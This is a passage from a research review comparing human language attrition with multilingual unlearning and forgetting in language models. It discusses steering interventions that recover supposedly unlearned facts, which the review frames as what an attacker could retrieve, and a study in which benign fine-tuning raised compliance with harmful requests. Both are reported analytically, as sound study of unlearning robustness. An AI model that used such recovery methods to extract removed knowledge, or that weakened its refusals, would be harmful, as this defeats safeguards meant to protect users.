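The strongest evidence for suppression comes from an experiment in which Xiang and colleagues changed the internal states of Qwen and Gemma as the models answered questions. The change, derived from English questions about authors outside the forget set, restored about 50 percent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma. It also worked to varying degrees in the other four languages. Random changes of the same size had a much smaller and less consistent effect.

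The intervention contained no facts about the forgotten authors, so the restored answers must have come from the model itself. This makes it a cleaner test than relearning, where the new training might supply some of the missing information. Guessing can't explain much of the recovery, because Qwen scored only 4 to 16 points out of 100 when questioned in a language in which it hadn't learned the facts, and it would probably score lower by guessing alone.

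The percentages are upper bounds for this intervention because the researchers chose its settings using the forgotten facts. They are therefore a reasonable estimate of what a well-placed attacker could recover, but not of what an ordinary user would see. The half that stayed missing in Qwen may be lost, or the intervention may have been too crude to recover it.

Xiang and colleagues also found suppression in Gemma when they used gradient ascent or negative preference optimization, neither of which rewards refusals. The best recovery scores were between 42 and 81 percent, depending on the method and language. An intervention derived from Chinese questions also worked on Qwen, with scores of 38 to 68 percent, so whatever blocks the answers is not closely tied to English.

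### Removing what the languages share

Lizzo and Heck tried to remove the shared part of the knowledge directly. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, they identified the directions in a model's weights that encode the forget set in each language. They then separated the directions that the languages have in common from those specific to one language. If $u$ is a shared direction and $v$ is a direction for Spanish, the part of $v$ specific to Spanish is

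$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{u \cdot u}\,u$$

The subtraction takes out whatever $v$ has in common with $u$, and leaves a remainder at right angles to it.

Removing the shared component made the model pass TOFU's forgetting test in every language, with little damage to its other abilities. Removing one language's remainder caused forgetting in that language and almost none in the others.

The first result is less surprising than it sounds, because Lizzo and Heck defined the shared component as what all the languages use to encode the facts, so removing it was likely to hurt performance in all of them. The more informative result is that they could remove it without doing much general damage.

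The second result is better evidence about access and storage. Removing the Spanish remainder stopped the model from answering in Spanish but not in the other languages. If each language held its own complete copy of a fact as well as the shared one, the model should still have been able to answer in Spanish from the shared copy. A Spanish answer therefore seems to need both the shared component and the Spanish remainder. This looks like a loss of access, since the fact survives but the model can no longer reach or express it in Spanish.

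Lizzo and Heck present these two results in a chart without the underlying numbers, so it is hard to judge how complete the separation was. TOFU's test measures only behaviour, so passing it in every language doesn't prove that the facts are gone. The experiment didn't include a relearning test.

In the rest of the paper, six methods that work by further training failed to make forgetting spread between English and Spanish, while Lizzo and Heck's own method, which removes directions from the weights, succeeded. This is not good evidence that a method has to reach the shared component, because the other six mostly failed even in the language used for unlearning. On Llama 3, for example, none of them passed the test in English after unlearning in English, so there was no successful removal to spread.

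### Changing one layer at a time

A method called MUTE aims at the shared part by choosing where in the model to make changes. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, look for layers where the languages converge, then adjust one of those layers and freeze the rest. (This is not the team behind the toxicity experiments.) They use two measures of convergence. One is how similarly the model arranges the same set of questions in different languages. The other is

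$$\text{specificity} = \bar{s}_{same} - \bar{s}_{different}$$

where $\bar{s}_{same}$ is the average similarity between sentences in the same language that have different meanings, and $\bar{s}_{different}$ is the same average for sentences in different languages. A value near zero means that the layer doesn't group sentences by language. In Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers, both measures pointed to layers 8 to 23.

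Li and colleagues first trained the model on school chemistry, history and law questions in seven languages. They then used RMU, one of the three methods Skow and colleagues tested, to remove the chemistry in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers in the other four languages (German, French, Hindi and Italian).

| Layer changed | Chemistry | History and law |
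|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 52 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 32 |
| 9 | 1 | 47 |
| 16 | 0 | 50 |
| 30 | 72 | 52 |

Changing a middle layer removed chemistry knowledge even in languages not used in the unlearning, and did little other damage. Changing layer 2 severely damaged the model's abilities overall, while changing layer 30 had almost no effect, even in English.

Other results in the paper fit the theory less well. In Qwen, the measures pointed to layers 19 to 24, but changing layer 12 cut chemistry scores from 43 to 2 percent on average, while changing layer 19 cut them only to 16 percent and changing layer 23 only to 34 percent. In Llama, SimNPO worked as well at layer 3 as at layer 9, with slightly less damage to history and law. So convergence between languages isn't a reliable guide to the best layer. But changing a single layer near the end removed little knowledge in all three models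 tested.

Li and colleagues also argue that MUTE erases the knowledge rather than hiding it. They measured the probability that the model's internal states assigned to the correct answers, and found that changing layer 9 reduced it from 29 to 1.5 percent in English. But before the model was taught the questions, the figure was 23 percent, about what guessing among the four options would give. A model that had only lost the chemistry knowledge should return to roughly that level. Falling far below it suggests that the method disrupts how the model processes chemistry questions, which could leave the knowledge in place. Without a relearning test or an attempt to restore the answers, we can't tell whether the knowledge is still there.

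The task may also have made spread easier, because the model only had to keep its knowledge of history and law, which are much easier to tell apart from chemistry than one invented author is from another.

### Why suppression spreads anyway

These results suggest that a removal will spread to other languages if it reaches the part of the model that the languages share. Training every layer doesn't guarantee this. When Li and colleagues applied gradient ascent in Hindi to all of Llama's layers, chemistry scores fell from 64 to 2 percent in Hindi and didn't change in any other language. The training could have altered the shared layers, but it evidently lowered the Hindi scores without disturbing what the other languages depended on.

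Qwen is harder to reconcile with the rule. Unlearning seemed to leave its shared middle layers largely intact, but removing facts in English cut its Turkish score by more than half.

Part of the answer may be that the late layers are where the change becomes visible, and not the only place where training made it. Xiang and colleagues adjusted all of Qwen's weights, and small early changes can grow as they pass through later layers. Their own measurements give some support for this. Let $d_i$ be the change in the model's internal state for question $i$ at a given layer, and split it into the average change $g$ and a remainder $e_i$ specific to the question:

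$$d_i = g + e_i, \qquad \lVert g \rVert \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The inequality holds because averaging changes can cancel them out but can't make them larger. For most languages, the size of $g$ stayed about the same from the first layers to the last, while the average size of $d_i$ was small in the early layers and grew sharply near the end. A larger share of the change was therefore common to all the forgotten questions in the early layers. Changing layer 30 alone failed, which also suggests that unlearning depends on earlier layers, although nobody appears to have tried changing all the late layers together.

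An intervention derived from English restored answers in Turkish, Russian and Chinese, so the languages seem to share both the fact and something that blocks the answer. If an English question and its Turkish translation have similar representations by the model's middle layers, late layers that have learned to block the English answer may also block the Turkish one, even if the fact itself is unchanged.

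This would also allow for cases where removal doesn't spread. The block could work in every language but be triggered only by some versions of a question. Removing facts in English had no measurable effect on facts that Qwen had learned in Chinese, although the same kind of intervention restored Chinese answers particularly well. Skow and colleagues' Hindi experiment also fits, since the model still gave the forgotten answer when the question was in the other script. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, and no single study has tested it.

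The rule therefore needs to cover both what a method changes and how many languages use it:

| What the method changes | Used by many languages | Used by one language |
|---|---|---|
| The stored fact | Widespread loss, hard to reverse | Loss of that language's own copy |
| Access to the fact | Widespread loss, easier to reverse | Loss in one language, with the fact still available in others |

Most of Xiang and colleagues' results seem to belong in the lower row. Lizzo and Heck's removal of the shared component may belong in the upper left, but it could equally be widespread loss of access. So an engineer who finds that a model no longer produces a fact in any language can't conclude that the fact has been erased.

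A relearning test modelled on the adoptee studies could help distinguish between the two rows. Researchers could remove a set of invented facts in English until the model can no longer recall them in Turkish either, then teach it some of them again in Turkish. They would compare how quickly it learns with how quickly a model trained on everything except those facts does. If the unlearned model learned them faster, some trace must have survived. Teaching both models an equal number of new facts would show whether the advantage was specific to the forgotten ones.

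## Where models forget differently from people

The comparison with emigrants is easiest to check in models that learned their languages one after the other, as emigrants do. Several teams have trained such models, and the models lose their first language much faster and more completely than people usually do.

### One language, then another

Constantinescu and colleagues trained two kinds of small model on six passes through about 600 million tokens of English, then trained them for just as long on German or Finnish, with no more English. This is like a person moving abroad and never hearing or reading English again. The models' English deteriorated quickly, and by the end they predicted English text so poorly that the researchers concluded the models had forgotten almost all of it. This is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something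 new. The loss did not occur when the second phase mixed English with the new language.

Longer early training didn't prevent the forgetting. In another experiment, models made 48 passes through German or Finnish text before switching to English, and still lost much of their first language. The team ran each condition only once and measured the loss in different languages from the earlier experiment, so the extra training may have helped a little, but it clearly didn't prevent much of the loss.

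Longer training on a first language seems to have made the speech models in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* forget more of it, rather than protecting it. Koga, Kando and Miyao trained HuBERT models on recordings of adults talking to young children, first in English for between 5,000 and 120,000 steps, then in Japanese or French. They tested whether the models could tell similar sounds apart, for example by treating "dig" in a new voice as closer to another "dig" than to "dog". After the switch, the models with the longest English training tended to lose the most accuracy, while those with the shortest improved.

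This may simply be because a model trained for only 5,000 steps is still bad at telling sounds apart, so more speech in any language can help it. A well-trained model has less room to improve and more accuracy to lose. Koga and colleagues plotted the change in accuracy, which doesn't show which models ended up better at English. They also trained only two models per condition. The safest conclusion is that longer training didn't make English resistant to forgetting.

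In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues paired English with Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek and switched languages halfway through training. After the switch, error on first-language text rose sharply and stayed high. When English came first, error on English text rose least after a switch to Dutch, more after Spanish or Polish, and most after Greek. So relatedness protected English here, as expected if practice in one language also helps similar languages. But with one model for each pair, there are only four data points, and Greek also differs from English in script.

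Arnett and colleagues also tested structural priming. English can express the same event as "the cook shows a hat to the boxer" or "the cook shows the boxer a hat", and Dutch has a similar choice. They gave the model a sentence in its first language, then compared the probabilities of the two structures in its second language. Even after catastrophic forgetting, the first sentence still made the matching structure more likely in all the Dutch and Spanish models and in one of the two Polish ones, although the effect was smaller than in models that had continued training on both languages.

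The models could therefore still use some first-language grammar even after they had become bad at predicting first-language text. This is one of the better matches with people, who tend to lose words before basic grammar, perhaps because using the second language also exercises the patterns it shares with the first. The lack of clear priming in the Greek models fits that explanation, since Greek forms its passives differently from English.

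### Making a model less plastic

One explanation for why adults keep their first language is that the brain becomes less plastic, or less able to change, as it matures. Constantinescu and colleagues imitated this with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017 to limit catastrophic forgetting. It adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for earlier learning:

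$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{L2}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the second language. $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of first-language training, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's first-language predictions depend on weight $i$. To calculate it, researchers sample next tokens from the model's own predictions, find the gradient of each token's log-probability with respect to the weight, and average the squared gradients.

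The effect is easiest to see for a single weight. Suppose first-language training left it at $a$, and the second language alone would move it to $b$, with a loss of $\frac{h}{2}(\theta - b)^2$ around that point. Adding the penalty moves the minimum to

$$\theta = \frac{h\,b + \lambda F\,a}{h + \lambda F}$$

If $\lambda F$ equals $h$, the weight stops halfway between $a$ and $b$, however long training continues. If $\lambda F$ is nine times $h$, the weight moves only a tenth of the way from $a$ to $b$. So EWC should limit how much of a second language the model can learn, as well as how fast it learns.

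Constantinescu and colleagues found that models trained with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) kept much of their first language but learned the second less well, and even 48 passes through the second-language data didn't close the gap. Fully preserving the first language raised the loss on the second by about 1.5 nats. If that figure is per token, the correct next token became about 4.5 times less probable on average.

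This pattern resembles an adult who keeps a first language but never fully masters a second. But the researchers added the loss of plasticity themselves and chose $\lambda$ so that the model ended up about equally good at both languages. The experiment shows that reduced plasticity can produce a human-like result in a model, but not that it explains the result in people.

EWC could also be useful in unlearning. Before removing a fact in English, an engineer could calculate $F$ on Turkish text to protect the model's general command of Turkish. But if the two languages use the same weights for that fact, the penalty should also make the removal less likely to carry over to Turkish.

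Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, looked for the effects of EWC inside a tiny two-layer model. They trained it on 2,490 English sentences, then on the same number in German or Finnish. With EWC, the weights most important for English moved about 6 percent less. But EWC changed the similarity between the model's old and new representations of English by less than 0.001 in both main layers.

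Benymon and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they are very weak evidence about attrition. The researchers ran each condition once, with 20 test sentences per language, and did not measure how well the model still handled English. After only 70 training steps, the model probably had little English to lose. They used the same $\lambda$ of 20 that Constantinescu and colleagues had used for GPT-2, but the size of their $F$ values depended on how many batches of text they processed, so the same setting could have given much weaker protection.

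### Adapting an English model to another language

Engineers often adapt a mainly English model by continuing its training on text in another language. This is the closest practical counterpart to attrition by competition. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, did this with Llama 2 and 4.7 billion tokens of Basque. They then tested whether the model could still pick up a pattern from a few examples. A prompt might contain several lists of numbers, each followed by its largest number, and then a new list whose largest number the model has to give.

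| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | Pattern test | Questions in Basque |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 45% | 27% |
| Basque only | 20% | 29% |
| Basque with 20% English throughout | 43% | 34% |
| English in the first tenth of training only | 43% | 35% |
| Basque only, with averaged weights | 43% | 35% |

When the model trained only on Basque, its accuracy on the pattern test fell almost to zero in the first few steps, then partly recovered to 20 percent. That is below the 31 percent expected from picking an item from each list at random. Yet the model learned to predict Basque text about as well as the one that also trained on English, so the damage did not show up in the usual measure of training progress.

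The abrupt switch seems to have caused most of the loss. Without English, the weights moved further in the first ten steps than they did over the whole run with English. The success of weight averaging is harder to explain. According to the published formula, it kept only 8 percent of each update in the Basque run, which should act like a much lower learning rate. But when Elhady and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold, accuracy on the pattern test still fell to 29 percent.

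The loss was also far from universal. Llama 3.1, which already predicted Basque well, scored 41 percent both before and after training on Basque alone. But when Llama 2 was trained on Arabic or Indonesian, adding English didn't prevent a large drop. This isn't quite language attrition either, because the test didn't measure the model's English. It measured a general skill, such as finding the largest number in a list, which we wouldn't expect people to lose after moving to a country with another language.

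Refusals are closer to the behaviours engineers care about. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers in one of nine languages, then made 440 harmful requests. Both Llama models complied with more of the English requests after training in any of the languages. The larger Gemma model generally complied with fewer English requests after training in other languages, but training in Portuguese made it comply with four times as many requests in Portuguese.

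Competition between languages can't be the main cause of the Llama result, since training in English weakened refusals too. Any further training may disturb them. The experiment is a good reason to retest a model's English refusals after adapting it to another language, but it doesn't support the claim that the new language generally weakens them.

In other cases, training in one language mostly helps the rest. *Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) trained nine models on one of four benchmarks in one of 11 languages. Scores on the same benchmark in the other languages rose by 1.25 points on average, and fell by a point or more in only 7.1 percent of cases. The training used small add-on modules that left the original weights unchanged. When Elhady and colleagues tried similar modules for Basque, the model kept most of its skill on the pattern test but hardly improved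 on questions in Basque. Models seem to keep old abilities more easily when training changes them less, but they can also learn less as a result.

### Why adults keep their first language

Adults who emigrate rarely lose their first language entirely, but models later trained only on a second language can lose almost all of the first. Engineers therefore can't use evidence from emigrants to predict how much a model will forget. Nor does that evidence justify assuming that a language is safe because the model learned it first or trained on it for longer.

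One could still defend the comparison by pointing out that the emigrants had much more contact with their first language than the models did. Emigrants use it to phone relatives, read the news and talk to themselves. A fairer comparison would be with mixed training, which prevented the loss in Constantinescu and colleagues' experiment. The Korean adoptees in France, who did lose all contact with Korean, could no longer recognise it.

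This probably explains part of the difference. But the adoptees were children when they stopped hearing Korean, and studies of adult emigrants disagree about whether contact affects attrition. Standard training practice may explain some of the rest. Engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Constantinescu and colleagues raised it again for the second language. This made the model more plastic at the point where an adult would be less plastic.

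### Minutes instead of years

Luo and colleagues' bilingual model almost stopped producing French within 100 steps, which covered about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the text in its original training. A thousandth of a thirty-year-old's life is 11 days. The number of years that emigrants have spent abroad is therefore not useful for estimating how many steps a model needs to lose a language.

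Models may still lose a language in the same order as people. After the model had largely stopped producing French, it could still use a French passage to predict the English sentence that followed. This resembles people who understand words they can no longer produce. A model that had trained on English for 100 steps recovered French almost immediately, but after 1,000 steps or more, relearning took nearly as long as it did for a model that had never seen French.

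If human attrition follows the same order, the savings people show when relearning a language after decades suggest that they are still in the early stage, though this inference rests on one small model. The gap in speed between models and people is smaller for individual words, since 15 minutes of naming pictures in English made newly learned Spanish words harder to recall.

### Forgetting through disuse

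A stored model doesn't forget through disuse, so attrition from disuse can't help predict what unlearning will do. But something like disuse can happen during training. Besides the bilingual model, Luo and colleagues trained models on an artificial grammar, then continued training them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules but lost the ability to interpret them only much later. The researchers attribute this slow loss to random movement of the weights.

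With the training method, each update changes a weight by roughly $\eta$, the learning rate. If every update pushes the weight in the same direction, it moves a distance $D$ in about $D/\eta$ steps. If the directions are random, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so moving the same distance takes about $(D/\eta)^2$ steps. When $D/\eta$ is 100, that means 100 steps if the direction is constant and 10,000 if it is random.

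Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time it takes to suppress a behaviour, but quadruple the time it takes to lose the underlying representation. The results followed this pattern. Training neither pushed the models to lose the unused rules nor maintained them, which is much closer to disuse than to competition. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero during training, can make models lose the rules sooner.

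So a long enough unlearning run could damage a language simply because the retain set doesn't include it. This would look as if the unlearning had spread from another language, but the damage should also affect unrelated facts. Testing some of those facts in each language would help distinguish the two.

### Keeping to one language

After bilingual people use one language, the other may stay inhibited for a short time. But answering a question in Spanish doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't weaken the model's English in the next conversation. Laboratory evidence that people slow down more in their dominant language when they mix languages is therefore no reason to expect English to be especially vulnerable in models.

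Models still need some way to produce the right language, and that can fail even when the knowledge survives. Qwen2 answered in Chinese after unlearning in English, but many of its answers were correct. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) gives similar evidence. Further training made Llama 3 worse at translating between languages that the new data didn't cover, but for the affected language pairs, instructions in the target language worked substantially better than English ones.

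Some apparent language loss in models is a failure to choose the right language, so human research on language control is a useful source of questions. But the mechanism may differ from the one in people. When different instructions improve a model's results, they may be making one language more likely without inhibiting the others.

### Penalizing chosen content

Unlearning penalizes chosen content, whereas emigrants don't try to forget particular words. This difference weakens the prediction most, because it can make relatedness between languages a risk instead of a protection.

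Attrition research is a better guide to the side effects of adapting a model to a new language, where no one has chosen a behaviour to remove, than to the effects of deliberate suppression. Even for these side effects, the match is loose, as the mixed results for refusals show.

Competition could also affect the retain set, although Xiang and colleagues found almost no sign of this in Qwen. Competition might contribute to the rebound Lu and Koehn saw in untreated languages.
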